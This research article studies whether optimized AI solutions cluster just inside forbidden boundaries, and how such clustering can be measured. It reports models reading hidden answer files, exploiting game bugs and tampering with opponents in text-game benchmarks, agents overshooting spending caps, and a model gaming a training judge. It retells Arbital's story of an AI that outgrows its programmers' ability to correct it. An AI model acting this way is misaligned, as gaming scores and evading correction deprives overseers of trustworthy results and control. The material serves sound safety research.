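# Measuring whether optimized solutions concentrate at the boundary of allowed behavior

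## The prediction and its rival explanations

The nearest unblocked strategy is a predicted failure in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In this failure, designers forbid the solution that a powerful search process would have produced, and the process returns the most similar solution still allowed. If the prediction is right, the solutions that strong optimization finds should cluster just inside the boundary of what the rules allow, and each new rule should move the cluster a short distance without dispersing it. The idea dates from the 2010s and began as an argument, without experimental evidence. Developers have since seen many AI systems find a new trick after someone blocked an old one. That observation fits the prediction, but it also fits two more mundane explanations, and the right remedy depends on which explanation is true.

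Suppose a commuter drives to the station every morning and parks wherever the walk is shortest, which is usually Station Road. Then the town bans commuter parking there. The next morning the commuter parks on Mill Lane, the first street around the corner.

The commuter is the solver, which is whatever does the searching. In AI, the solver may be a model in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), an evolutionary loop that breeds and selects programs, or a script that samples many answers and keeps the best. The score is the quantity that training or selection raises, here the shortness of the walk. The allowed set contains every parking spot that no rule forbids and no barrier blocks. The ban is a prohibition, which many AI papers call a patch. The written boundary is the corner of Station Road, where the ban stops. The town meant to spare the whole neighborhood, so the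 intended boundary lies several streets further out, and Mill Lane falls between the two. In AI research, an exploit is a solution that earns a high score while defeating the purpose of the task, and reward hacking is producing one.

### The argument and its preconditions

The fullest statement of the argument is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work whose alignment pages Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote. It describes an imaginary AI whose utility function (a score for each possible outcome, which the AI tries to maximize) measures human happiness. While the AI is weak, its best plans are pleasant ones, such as organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then add computing power, which widens the range of plans, and giving people heroin scores highest. They notice in time and subtract 100 points for any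 event in which the AI administers heroin.

The AI's next plan is to use cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the current schedule, and the best plan becomes researching a new drug that isn't on any list. When they penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, the best plan is to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers penalize persuasion, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. But it grows more capable until they can no longer edit it against its will, and then it finds the option of altering human brains to release large amounts of their own opiates. The story assumes favorable conditions for the programmers, who see the heroin plan before the AI carries it out and, for most of the story, can rewrite the AI's goals without resistance.

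The AI starts round i with preferences Uᵢ, and the best attainable plan is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives new preferences Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. For a while the best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is acceptable. Then the range of plans widens again and the optimum shifts to Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ, with the smallest change that escapes Pᵢ. The programmers then have to add another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁.

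Each round of this story changes both the penalty and the range of plans, but an experiment has to change them one at a time. Arbital's opening summary changes only the penalty. The programmers penalize X, and the next-best plan may be a close variant of X that escapes the penalty. This variant was already the second choice, as Mill Lane was, so it should appear as soon as the rule takes effect. In the longer version, the rule works until the solver grows stronger and can consider more plans, as if the commuter learned a year later of an alley behind Station Road. A test that ended as soon as good behavior appeared under the new rule would miss this relapse.

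The three preconditions listed in the entry are as useful for designing a test as for judging the argument, because there is no reason to expect a positive result from an experiment that lacks any of them.

- The AI must be a consequentialist, choosing actions by what they lead to, or must run some other search in which whatever promoted X would also promote something similar. Heroin scores well because it produces the measured happiness, and cocaine produces it too.
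- The domain must be rich, with more relevant neighbors around X than anyone can be sure of having described. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If a player's utility function penalizes the center square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works almost like the center while escaping the definition of "center".
- The AI must lack an exact specification of what the designers value in that domain. Chess programs have one, since the rules define checkmate, and so nobody has to keep patching a program's idea of winning. A very early program with poor judgment is another matter. If it kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, a ban on that move might well send the queen to the left edge for the same strange reason.

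The third condition rests on a claim about how much detail human concepts hide. The word "poisonous" picks out a set of molecules with a very complicated shape, and a list of examples marked "not this" is unlikely to capture the whole shape. Arbital also cites human behavior. When a law bans a profitable practice, those who profit and expect to answer only for the letter of the law very often move to a neighboring practice that barely complies. The entry concedes that people obeying laws are a poor model for algorithms, but the example does show that the pattern can occur in at least one kind of searcher.

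A recent theorem puts the second and third conditions on a mathematical footing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy for the designer's true reward. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must carry if the result is to stay above a safety threshold T. Their lower bound, in bits, is

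(1/p) × [T log₂(T/ε) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − ε))].

Here ε is a small number that reflects what the designer gets when a capable agent optimizes a goal unrelated to the designer's own, and p is the best chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. The bound includes the factor 1/p because any one safe outcome the designer names may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of fallbacks. With T = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. It becomes too large to supply in cases like the authors' coding agent, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list of fallbacks might run to millions or billions. The authors grant that designers can typically patch any one failure once they have identified it, but argue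 that there are too many to list beforehand. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and the danger comes from the agent being competent.

This supports part of the prediction. It gives a reason to expect another failure after each patch, but not to expect the next failure to resemble the last, because the theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes (or, in an extended version, of different clusters of outcomes) as independent. Predicting the "nearest" solution also requires assuming that similar solutions earn similar scores. That assumption holds for parking spots but is less clear for computer programs, where changing one character can break a working solution.

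Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different kind of objection in a reply under the Arbital entry. He found the concern basically sensible but read it as an argument against one way of building AI, which is to give a system an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize X minus an ad hoc list of exceptions, because such a design "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. He expected reasonable people to be working on designs that either work or fail for subtle reasons. Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble isolating their disagreement. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will be consequentialists, or will maximize anything over a rich space. Yudkowsky thought they would. He expected Christiano to disagree and cite approval-directed agents, which choose the action an overseer would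 rate most highly, but he bet that those agents would also turn out to maximize over a rich space once someone spelled out the architecture. He then promised to edit the entry to flag the preconditions.

Later practice partly supports each of them. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an automated loop that repairs grading rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a grader scores a model's answers. An adversary looks for answers that outscore an honest one, and the loop rewrites the rubric to close the gap. This patches a score one exploit at a time, which Christiano expected sensible people to avoid. Yet 1,175 of the 1,451 criteria that the loop accepted in its main run were positive, and only 276 were negative. A grader that relies mainly on positive criteria is fairly different from "maximize X, except for the following". Arbital also recommends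 that an AI work within a set of approved strategies rather than choose from everything not on a blacklist.

### Extremes of the whole space

Edge instantiation is easy to confuse with the nearest unblocked strategy. It is the idea that, for most goals anyone might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme of the whole space of solutions and looks bizarre to the person who wrote the goal, whether or not anything is prohibited. For example, if a machine is told to fill a cauldron and its score rises with the amount of water, the highest-scoring plan floods the workshop. If the machine is then forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of anything and builds smaller machines to carry the rest, it has found a nearest unblocked strategy, because building helpers gets around that rule. The flood was extreme but not close to the edge of any rule, so a measurement of distance to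 rules would not detect it.

The usual explanation for such extremes comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). When a system optimizes a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a shared resource limit forces trade-offs among them, each attribute has a floor, and the score depends on only some of them. If the optimization converges, every unscored attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resource on a scored attribute and score higher, so the optimization would not have converged.

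Their illustration is a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, with the sum of the four squares capped at 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. The designer's best outcome sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Optimizing a score that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and drops the others to zero, so the designer's total falls to about 14.1. This solution lies on three limits (the two floors at zero and the resource cap), none of which was added to stop bad behavior.

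An AI with a moderate target can also push some variable to an extreme. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's remark, considers an AI that should keep widget production v at 15 and is scored by −(v − 15)². In an uncertain world, its expected score is minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. An AI that already averages 15 widgets can still raise its expected score by driving the variance toward zero, for instance by building spare capacity and taking control of its suppliers. Production then looks ordinary although its variance is extremely low, so whether a solution counts as extreme depends on which variables someone measures.

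### When a limit shapes the solution

In economics, the shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable score rises as the limit is loosened. Suppose a solver chooses x to maximize the score −(x − 8)², which peaks at x = 8, but x may be at most 5. The score rises all the way up to the limit, so the solver picks 5 and scores −9. Raising the limit to 5.1 improves the best score to −8.41, a gain of 0.59 for a tenth of a unit. For very small changes, the gain is 6 per unit, which is the slope of the score, −2(x − 8), at x = 5, so the shadow price is 6. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the name with a firm that turns raw materials into goods, where the shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit of it. If the limit is 10 instead of 5, the solver picks 8, raising the limit to 11 changes nothing, and the shadow price is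 0.

Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, calls a limit binding if changing it changes the solution, and slack if small changes have no effect. Lazzati, in *Mathematics for Economics*, calls a limit binding or active whenever the solution touches it. The two definitions give different results for the rule that x may be at most 8. The best solution, 8, lies on that limit, but the shadow price is zero and the solver would choose 8 without the rule. For the alignment prediction, it is more useful to call a constraint active only if the best allowed solution touches the limit and relaxing the limit would move that solution. A solution's location can show that it touches the limit, but not that relaxing the limit would move it.

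The shadow price also indicates how large a penalty has to be. Lazzati suggests thinking of a limit as a fine for each unit of violation. In the worked case, a fine of 6 per unit above 5 keeps the solver at 5, but with a fine of 2 it goes to 7. Similarly, the 100 points in the heroin story exclude a plan only if its advantage over the alternatives is smaller than 100.

A solution that lies on a boundary need not be an exploit. One of Lazzati's exercises maximizes the product of two quantities when their total may not exceed 100 and the first may not exceed 40. The legitimate answer, 40 and 60, reaches both limits, with shadow prices of 40 on the total and 20 on the cap. When several rules apply, it also matters which of them constrain the solution. An example of Osborne's requires that x₁ + x₂ be at most 4 and x₁ + 3x₂ at most 9. The unconstrained optimum, (4, 4), breaks both rules, but the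 best allowed point, (2, 2), lies on the boundary of only the first.

How often good solutions lie on boundaries depends on the shape of the problem. John D. Cook, who writes on applied mathematics, contrasts an engineers' maxim, that in nature the optimum is almost always somewhere in the middle, with linear programming, where both the score and the limits are linear and there is always an optimum at a corner. He suggests that a boundary optimum may be a sign that the model has left something out. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out that when policies are described by how often they take each action in each state, the possible policies form a many-sided solid and expected reward is a linear function on it. The path of steepest improvement therefore runs along the surface of that solid after at most one segment through the interior,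 whether or not there is anything to exploit. This surface marks the limits of what any policy can do in that environment, not the limits of what it is allowed to do.

Even a strong optimizer may choose a solution away from the boundary. Suppose the earlier score has a second, slightly lower peak, so that the solver gets whichever is larger of −(x − 8)² and −1 − (x − 2)². If x may be at most 7.5, the best choice is 7.5, the nearest unblocked solution, with a score of −0.25. If x may be at most 5, the edge scores −9 and the second peak scores −1, so the best choice is 2. A solver that only takes small uphill steps would still stop at 5, because the score falls at first as x moves away from the edge. A narrow ban is therefore more likely than a wide one to put the best solution at the boundary, and a stronger search can end up further from the edge than a weaker one. The effect of search strength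 therefore has to be measured, and reinforcement learning experiments have begun to do so.

### Three explanations for the same observation

In the Mill Lane example, the commuter's car is parked just outside the ban. Under the alignment prediction, this is boundary-seeking. The walk gets shorter toward Station Road, so the commuter parks as close to it as the rules allow. If that is right, banning parking on Mill Lane will move the car to the next street along.

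The car could also be there through random exploration. Perhaps the commuter drives around with no plan and takes the first free space, which on some mornings is near the edge of the ban. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a similar pattern for some kinds of exploit, such as cheating when a model grades its own work. The models found the exploit by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more. In other cases, such as gaming a proxy metric, training rewarded the cheating from the start. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also says that early, simple algorithms found their exploits more or less by accident, while today's agents often look for another route when someone closes one. The effects of chance and score are hard to separate here, because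 reward reinforces an exploit as soon as the model has found it by luck. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the solver's new attempts lean toward the edge more than undirected wandering would.

The remaining possibility is that the ban was incomplete. The commuter may have used Mill Lane on many mornings before the ban, which never covered that street. The ban did not displace those trips, and a rule covering both streets might be enough.

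This is an awkward rival because the prediction also depends on prohibitions being incomplete. If the town's ban had covered everything the town meant to forbid, the nearest unblocked street would have been a harmless place to park. Every nearest unblocked exploit uses a gap between the written boundary and the intended one, so finding the gap doesn't distinguish the explanations. To do that, we need to know whether the solver moved into the gap in response to the rule or was already there.

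Suppose that over 100 mornings before the ban, the car was parked on Station Road 60 times, on Mill Lane 30 times and in the paid car park 10 times. If the ban rules out Station Road and the other two places keep their relative shares, Mill Lane's share rises to 75 percent without any new search. Finding the car there on 75 of 100 mornings after the ban would therefore reflect only the driver's old habits, while finding it there on 95 would mean that something else was drawing the driver to Mill Lane.

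Much of the evidence on AI systems lacks the "before" half of this comparison. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, the adversary attacked each rubric again after its first repair and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84 percent. This is strong evidence that exploits recur, but many of the 247 may have been available before the repair, with the adversary reporting a different one first. The paper describes the second attack as catching whatever the first rewrite still permitted, and the most common exploits across its runs were answers containing wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized.

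A solver that always gives its single best answer poses a further problem. If the commuter had parked on Station Road on all 100 mornings, there would be no other habits to keep in proportion, and any parking on Mill Lane afterward would count as movement. Yet the commuter's preferences need not have changed, since Mill Lane may always have been second on the list. The original argument works the same way, with the penalty removing the top plan and the next one taking its place. So "moved" has to describe what the solver does. Checking whether the second choice already ranked second requires a separate test, such as drawing many varied answers from the solver before the rule is added.

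## Defining the boundary and measuring distance to it

To say that the commuter parks just outside the ban, we have to decide which line marks its edge, how to measure distance from that line, and how small a distance counts as near. On a street, a map and a tape measure are enough. For an AI system that writes programs or plans, each decision is open to dispute, and a different choice can make a result disappear.

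### Which line and which quantity

The same act can fall inside the written boundary and outside the intended one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play text games with access to a file system containing planted shortcuts. In one game of Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the game's code padded short guesses with letters from the secret word. It rejected using this bug because that violated the rules, then began looking for where the game stored the secret word. The benchmark's standard Wordle prompt does not prohibit reading other files, but the designers count reading the answer as a hack. Experimenters therefore have to record where each solution falls relative to both boundaries.

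Measuring distance to a boundary requires knowing which quantity the rule limits, as well as where the limit is. *EAIR* (2026), a study of companies that run several AI agents together, let each agent approve customer compensation of up to $20 by itself and capped the total at $40 per quarter. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 simulated quarters, and in 47 of those, several agents together exceeded it through payments that each was allowed to make. Plotting single payments against the $20 limit would not reveal this overshoot. The overshoot is also weak evidence of boundary-seeking, because the agents may not have been thinking about the cap. The agent that crossed the cap could see the running total in about 69 percent of those quarters, but it explicitly acknowledged the cap in only one of the 48.

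Distance to the boundary is easy to measure when a rule limits a single number. *LiveMACE* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that trade in live markets, capped each asset at 15 percent of the portfolio, so the distance is 15 minus the asset's percentage share. One agent detected that a price rise had pushed its holding of the cryptocurrency ETH over the ceiling, and sold just enough to return to exactly 15 percent. It then ordered another coin, SOL, at 15 percent of the portfolio, and in the same round placed a second SOL order of the same size, apparently without accounting for the first. *LiveMACE* describes this as treating the ceiling as a target.

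An agent that uses the maximum allowed holding as its target will produce solutions at distance zero from the limit, even if a smaller holding would earn more. Raising the limit to 20 percent would probably move the agent's holding to 20 percent, so this test can't distinguish copying the limit from boundary-seeking. The experimenter also has to check that the score rises as the holding approaches the limit.

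### Boundary mass

Once there is a line and a ruler, the simplest summary is the share of cases that are allowed but close to the line. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, defines this share, the boundary mass, for firms under a legal threshold:

B = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1{0 ≤ θ − rᵢ ≤ ε}.

N is the number of firms, θ is the threshold, rᵢ is the riskiness of firm i's conduct, and ε is the width of the band that counts as near the threshold. The expression 1{…} equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise.

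Suppose the threshold is 0.58, the band is 0.045 wide, and five firms have conduct risks of 0.40, 0.52, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.60. Their distances to the threshold are 0.18, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. Two of the five distances lie between 0 and 0.045, so the boundary mass is 0.4. The firm at 0.60 is breaking the law, so it falls outside the band but is still one of the five. If the firm at 0.57 moves to 0.59, the boundary mass falls to 0.2 although conduct has become worse, so a report of boundary mass should always give the share of violations too. Judging whether 0.4 is high also requires an estimate of the boundary mass expected by chance, which the formula does not provide.

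### Conduct and signal in a simulated market

Xufeng He studied whether firms move closer to a legal limit when regulators publish their rules in machine-readable form (Rules-as-Code). A rule that a computer can check is easier to obey, but its exact limit is also easier to find. The simulation has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods, with 30 random seeds for each type of regulation. Results are averaged over the last 30 percent of each run, after most of the early exploration.

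Each firm chooses among seven strategies that range from exceeding the standard to openly violating it. It learns by tabular Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The reward is profit minus compliance costs, expected penalties, the cost of changing strategy and damage to reputation. Firms also copy profitable competitors, and do so more often when rules are machine-readable. Consumers choose among firms by price, quality, reputation and perceived risk.

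The regulator in this market observes only a noisy score computed from conduct. Reducing the noise can make firms appear to cluster near the threshold even if none of them changes its conduct. Suppose every firm has a conduct risk of 0.56, which is 0.02 inside the threshold, and the noise in the score follows a bell curve. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 35 percent of the scores fall between 0.535 and 0.58. If better software cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, about 97 percent do. An earlier version of the simulation was open to this artifact. The published version therefore tracks conduct as a separate quantity that adjusts gradually, and reports both conduct boundary mass, calculated from what firms do, and signal boundary mass, calculated from the regulator's scores.

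Replacing ambiguous rules with machine-readable ones, while keeping the threshold fixed, raised conduct mass from 0.367 to 0.411 and signal mass from 0.281 to 0.403. Someone with only the regulator's scores would have estimated the increase at 0.122, nearly three times the increase in conduct mass. The share of firms in violation also rose from 0.223 to 0.271, and consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202.

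In this model, machine-readability makes the scores more precise, speeds up firms' adjustment, and spreads imitation. In a smaller set of runs, Xufeng He switched on only the more precise scores. Signal mass reached 0.370, most of the way to its full value, while conduct mass reached only 0.376. So the more precise scores accounted for much of the apparent clustering, but the real movement in conduct needed faster adjustment and imitation.

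AI experiments face the same problem. A program's actions are its conduct, and a grader's or detector's report about them is a signal. If a laboratory improves its exploit detector between two rounds of training, exploits near the edge of a rule may appear more common because the detector now places them correctly.

### When the threshold moves

Three other versions of the simulation let the regulator respond. In the simplest, the regulator revises the threshold and the audit rate when harm or clustering rises. Consumer harm fell from 0.202 to 0.194, but conduct mass barely changed, with an average difference from static machine-readable rules of −0.002 (95 percent interval −0.008 to 0.003). Many firms moved close to the new threshold. A regulator that used Q-learning did better on conduct mass (0.382) but changed the rules far more often.

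The most effective design, which the study calls anti-gaming, varies the audit margins at random and reviews firms on either side of the line if their results look harmful. It lowered conduct mass by 0.032 and harm by 0.025 without raising the expected number of audits. Runs that removed one component at a time showed that the review of harmful results accounted for most of the effect. Even so, the share of firms using edge strategies fell only from 0.868 to 0.802.

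A change in the threshold can also remove a firm from the boundary mass when the firm itself has not changed. A firm at 0.56 is 0.02 inside a threshold of 0.58. If the regulator tightens the threshold to 0.55, the firm becomes a violator and drops out of the boundary mass. If the regulator loosens it to 0.62, the firm is 0.06 inside and drops out as well. After any rule change, an experimenter should therefore record the movement of the threshold and the movement of the solutions separately, and keep observing long enough for the solutions to adjust.

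### How wide is near?

The main results use a band of 0.045. Xufeng He recalculated them with a narrower and a wider one.

| Band width ε | Change in conduct mass, ambiguous to machine-readable rules | Change in signal mass, same comparison | Change in conduct mass, static machine-readable rules to anti-gaming design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | +0.035 | +0.073 | −0.028 |
| 0.045 | +0.045 | +0.122 | −0.032 |
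| 0.080 | +0.012 | +0.137 | +0.001 |

With the widest band, the effect of machine-readable rules on conduct shrinks by almost three quarters and the benefit of the anti-gaming design disappears. This happens because of the target margins that the simulation assigns to its strategies. A target margin is the distance from the threshold that a firm aims for. It is 0.008 for the "aggressive edge" strategy, 0.028 for "boundary test", 0.040 for "loophole shift", 0.070 for "lean compliance" and 0.120 for ordinary compliance. A band of 0.045 includes the loophole strategy but not lean compliance, while a band of 0.080 includes both. When the anti-gaming design leads a firm to move from a margin of 0.040 to 0.070, the firm stays inside the wide band, so the change isn't detected.

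These target margins also limit what the study can show about the world. Xufeng He wrote three near-the-line strategies into the menu, gave them low compliance costs (0.042 for aggressive edge, against 0.145 for ordinary compliance), and made imitation stronger under machine-readable rules, so the simulated firms did not discover for themselves that staying near the line is profitable. A firm that picked one of the seven strategies at random and went straight to its target would land in the 0.045 band three times in seven, or 43 percent of the time, slightly above the 0.411 that the learning firms reached. The level of boundary mass is therefore not very informative here, and the useful results are the differences between regimes. The study demonstrates a way of measuring clustering and shows that its assumptions are sufficient to produce it, but it is not evidence that real firms behave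 this way. He acknowledges this, noting that the p-values describe variation between random seeds and that the model does not estimate any actual market.

In an experiment on AI systems, a sensible precaution is to choose and justify the width of the band before looking at the results, then publish the full distribution of distances so that readers can try other widths. The width might be based on measurement error, since a band narrower than that error mostly counts noise.

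### Distance between programs and plans

Most solutions that AI systems produce can't be placed on a number line with a threshold for what is allowed. In Arbital's story, the cocaine plan is supposed to be close to the heroin plan, but it isn't obvious how to measure that distance. For programs, researchers can compare at least four things: the text, a learned representation of the text, the program's behavior, and a judgment about its mechanism.

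Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Its weakness is that a small edit can greatly change what a program does. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) gives the example of two programs that plan a route through a set of cities. One always goes to the nearest unvisited city and the other to the farthest, but their code differs only in using "argmin" or "argmax". Conversely, the same search procedure can look quite different when written with a loop instead of a function that calls itself. Zhang and Lu scored such pairs with a range of existing measures, where 1 means identical, and with their own measure, BehaveSim, which compares the sequences of intermediate solutions that two programs pass through.

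| Measure | Similar text, different behavior and results | Different text, same behavior and results | Different text and behavior, same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax tree | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Embedding (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Identical outputs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intermediate solutions (BehaveSim) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

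The text-based measures rank the pairs in the wrong order for comparing what programs do. BehaveSim does better, but it works only for algorithms that improve a solution step by step, and its score of 0.73 for programs that behave differently is still rather high.

Even two versions of edit distance can give different results for the same change. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared functions that had a security flaw with their repaired versions. One repair changed about 10 of the 75 nodes in a syntax tree. An algorithm that compared the whole trees replaced large branches entirely, which took 60 operations and gave a similarity of 1 − 60/75 = 0.20. Restricting the comparison to the modified region gave 0.91.

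The same pair scored 0.96 by embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with related texts getting similar lists, and the usual distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Farhad and Dass compared flawed functions with their repaired versions using a model called CodeBERT and found an average cosine of 0.9988, or a distance of 0.0012. The two versions are meant to be on opposite sides of the boundary between vulnerable and safe code, so an embedding that places them this close together would be of little use for measuring how close a program is to the boundary set by a security rule.

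Which programs count as similar also depends on the embedding model. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two searches, one for programs in other languages that solved the same problem and one for programs by the same author. With CodeR, the first search had a correct match among its top ten results 99.6 percent of the time, and the second succeeded 48 percent of the time. With Llama-Embed-8B, the figures were 14 and 97 percent, so an experimenter who used it would be measuring style. Across all 14 models, the two success rates had a correlation of −0.93.

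Sun and colleagues then rewrote programs without changing what they did. Rewriting loops and branches moved the embeddings much less than adding code that never runs. For the model Voyage-Code-3, heavy edits of these two kinds produced shifts of 2.9 and 8.9, respectively, on a scale where 100 is a cosine distance of one. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity in code, found that renaming a variable changed the embedding by 0.0008. Lengthening the comments from 184 to 801 characters changed it by 0.033, which *CreativeBench* describes as small. But different models' solutions to the same task were only 0.081 apart on average, so the longer comments caused a shift 41 percent as large. If a solver reacts to a new rule by writing longer comments, an embedding could make an unchanged exploit look like a new one.

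Comparing programs by running them avoids these problems but introduces others. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) defines the distance between two programs as the share of common inputs on which their outputs differ, so programs that disagree on 3 of 100 inputs are 0.03 apart. By this measure, two sorting methods with entirely different logic are at distance zero. So are a genuine solution and a program that has memorized the expected answers to a set of tests, if the comparison uses only those tests, which is a more serious problem for research on exploits. Adding inputs helps, but *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs agree on infinitely many inputs. Doubrovinski (2025) concludes in *A metric on programs computing the same function* that treating programs as the same whenever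 they compute the same function is too coarse, while requiring identical source code is too strict.

### Judging whether two solutions work the same way

The prediction is that the new solution succeeds for much the same reason as the old one, so the most relevant comparison is between their mechanisms. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tried to make this judgment repeatable for written solutions to math problems. They counted two correct solutions as different if the solutions differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or point of view, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two people labeled each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80 percent of them. Word overlap and embeddings matched these labels poorly. By these measures, light rewording was enough to push two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different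 approaches.

A language model, GPT-5.2, did much better as a judge, matching the human labels on 85 percent of the pairs. It disagreed with the label on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both people had agreed, but on 10 of the 16 where they had disagreed and the researchers had settled the label themselves. The judge is therefore reliable on clear cases but no better than chance on contested ones, and small variations on a forbidden solution are likely to be contested.

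A judge also becomes unreliable once a solver trains against it. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for producing solutions that a judge built on a Qwen model put into different groups. Over training, the variety of approaches fell by 18 percent as measured by the Qwen judge and by 38 percent as measured by GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The model had learned to write solutions that looked distinct to the Qwen judge. The remedy is to measure with a judge that was not used to train the solver.

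Software testers use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, and must then work out how many separate bugs caused thousands of crashes. A common shortcut is to treat crashes as the same bug if the same functions were running when the program crashed. For one program studied in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), this would have overstated the number of bugs by two orders of magnitude. *FirmReBugger* (2026) shows that such shortcuts can both overcount and undercount bugs, because one bug can crash a program along different paths, and two bugs that corrupt the same variable can crash it at the same spot.

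*FuzzerAid* (2022) instead assigns two crashes to the same bug if a single minimal repair stops both. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system in which AI agents repair vulnerabilities, groups crashes on the same principle. The repair must be minimal because one that disabled the whole program would make every crash look like the same bug.

When this test is applied to exploits, the repair has to address the weakness that both solutions exploit. The prohibition itself can't serve as the repair, because any exploit that survives it would automatically count as different. In Arbital's story, the penalty on heroin does not stop the cocaine plan. A repaired measure of happiness that no longer responded to drugs would stop both plans, so they would count as one mechanism. Such a repair isn't always available, but when it is, it gives a firmer answer than any reading of the text.

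### Testbeds with a known boundary

Another way around these difficulties is to build the problem so that the boundary's location is known in advance. Ghasemzadeh, Babakhani and colleagues (2026), in *GNBG-C*, generate numerical problems in which a solver must minimize a cost subject to several limits. They start with a cost function whose lowest point, x*, they know, and then draw limits around that point. Limit j has the form

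gⱼ(x) = ψⱼ(z) − κbⱼ ≤ 0.

Here z is the displacement from x* as a fraction of the search range. The function ψⱼ determines the shape of the boundary and equals zero when z is zero. The slack bⱼ sets the margin at the best solution, and κ adjusts how much of the space is allowed. At x*, z is zero, so gⱼ(x*) = −κbⱼ. If bⱼ is zero, the boundary passes through the best solution. If the boundary is a straight wall across one coordinate, with bⱼ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the best solution lies a tenth of the search range inside it.

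The researchers generated 120 problems in eight groups, with one to five boundaries passing through the best solution, and confirmed that every problem had the intended number. They ran eight optimizers on these problems, for 28,800 runs in all. The strongest optimizer's average final gap to the best cost was 22.1 in the group with one such boundary and 40.3 in the group with five. The larger gap could also be due to the drop in the allowed share of the space, from about 24 percent to 0.3 percent.

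Ghasemzadeh and colleagues use Lazzati's looser definition, in which a limit is active whenever it touches the best solution. In their generator, x* has the lowest objective value in the entire space, so it would remain the best solution even if every limit were removed. This makes the generator useful as a negative control. A solver that finds x* will show high boundary mass without any boundary-seeking, and a method for detecting boundary-seeking should report none. The matching positive control would forbid x* and force the best solution to move. *GNBG-C* omits that case because the location of the new optimum would be unknown, although an experimenter could calculate it in a problem simple enough to solve by hand.

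The value of gⱼ is also an unreliable measure of distance because it depends on the scale of the coefficients, which range from 0.0001 to 10,000 in one group of problems. The limits 0.0001z ≤ 0 and 10,000z ≤ 0 have the same boundary, z = 0, but a solution at z = −0.01 has a slack of 0.000001 under the first and 100 under the second. With a fixed band of slack, the same solution can therefore count as near the boundary in one case and far from it in the other. Dividing the slack by the slope of the limit gives the correct distance, 0.01, in both cases.

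In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a program can check whether a language model has crossed the boundary. Roth and colleagues wrapped existing text games in a simulated file system and planted four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, the model could read a hidden file containing the answer or use a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read the opponent's private instructions or write text that the opponent would receive. Software flags each of these acts, so no human or AI judge has to interpret what happened.

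The researchers ran 12 models on 21 games. On average, the models used the code bug in 35 percent of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent, read the hidden answer in 13 percent and tampered with the opponent's input in 4 percent. Some models differed greatly from these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden answer in under 2 percent of runs but exploited the code bug in 36 percent, so planting a boundary in only one place would have given a misleading picture of its behavior.

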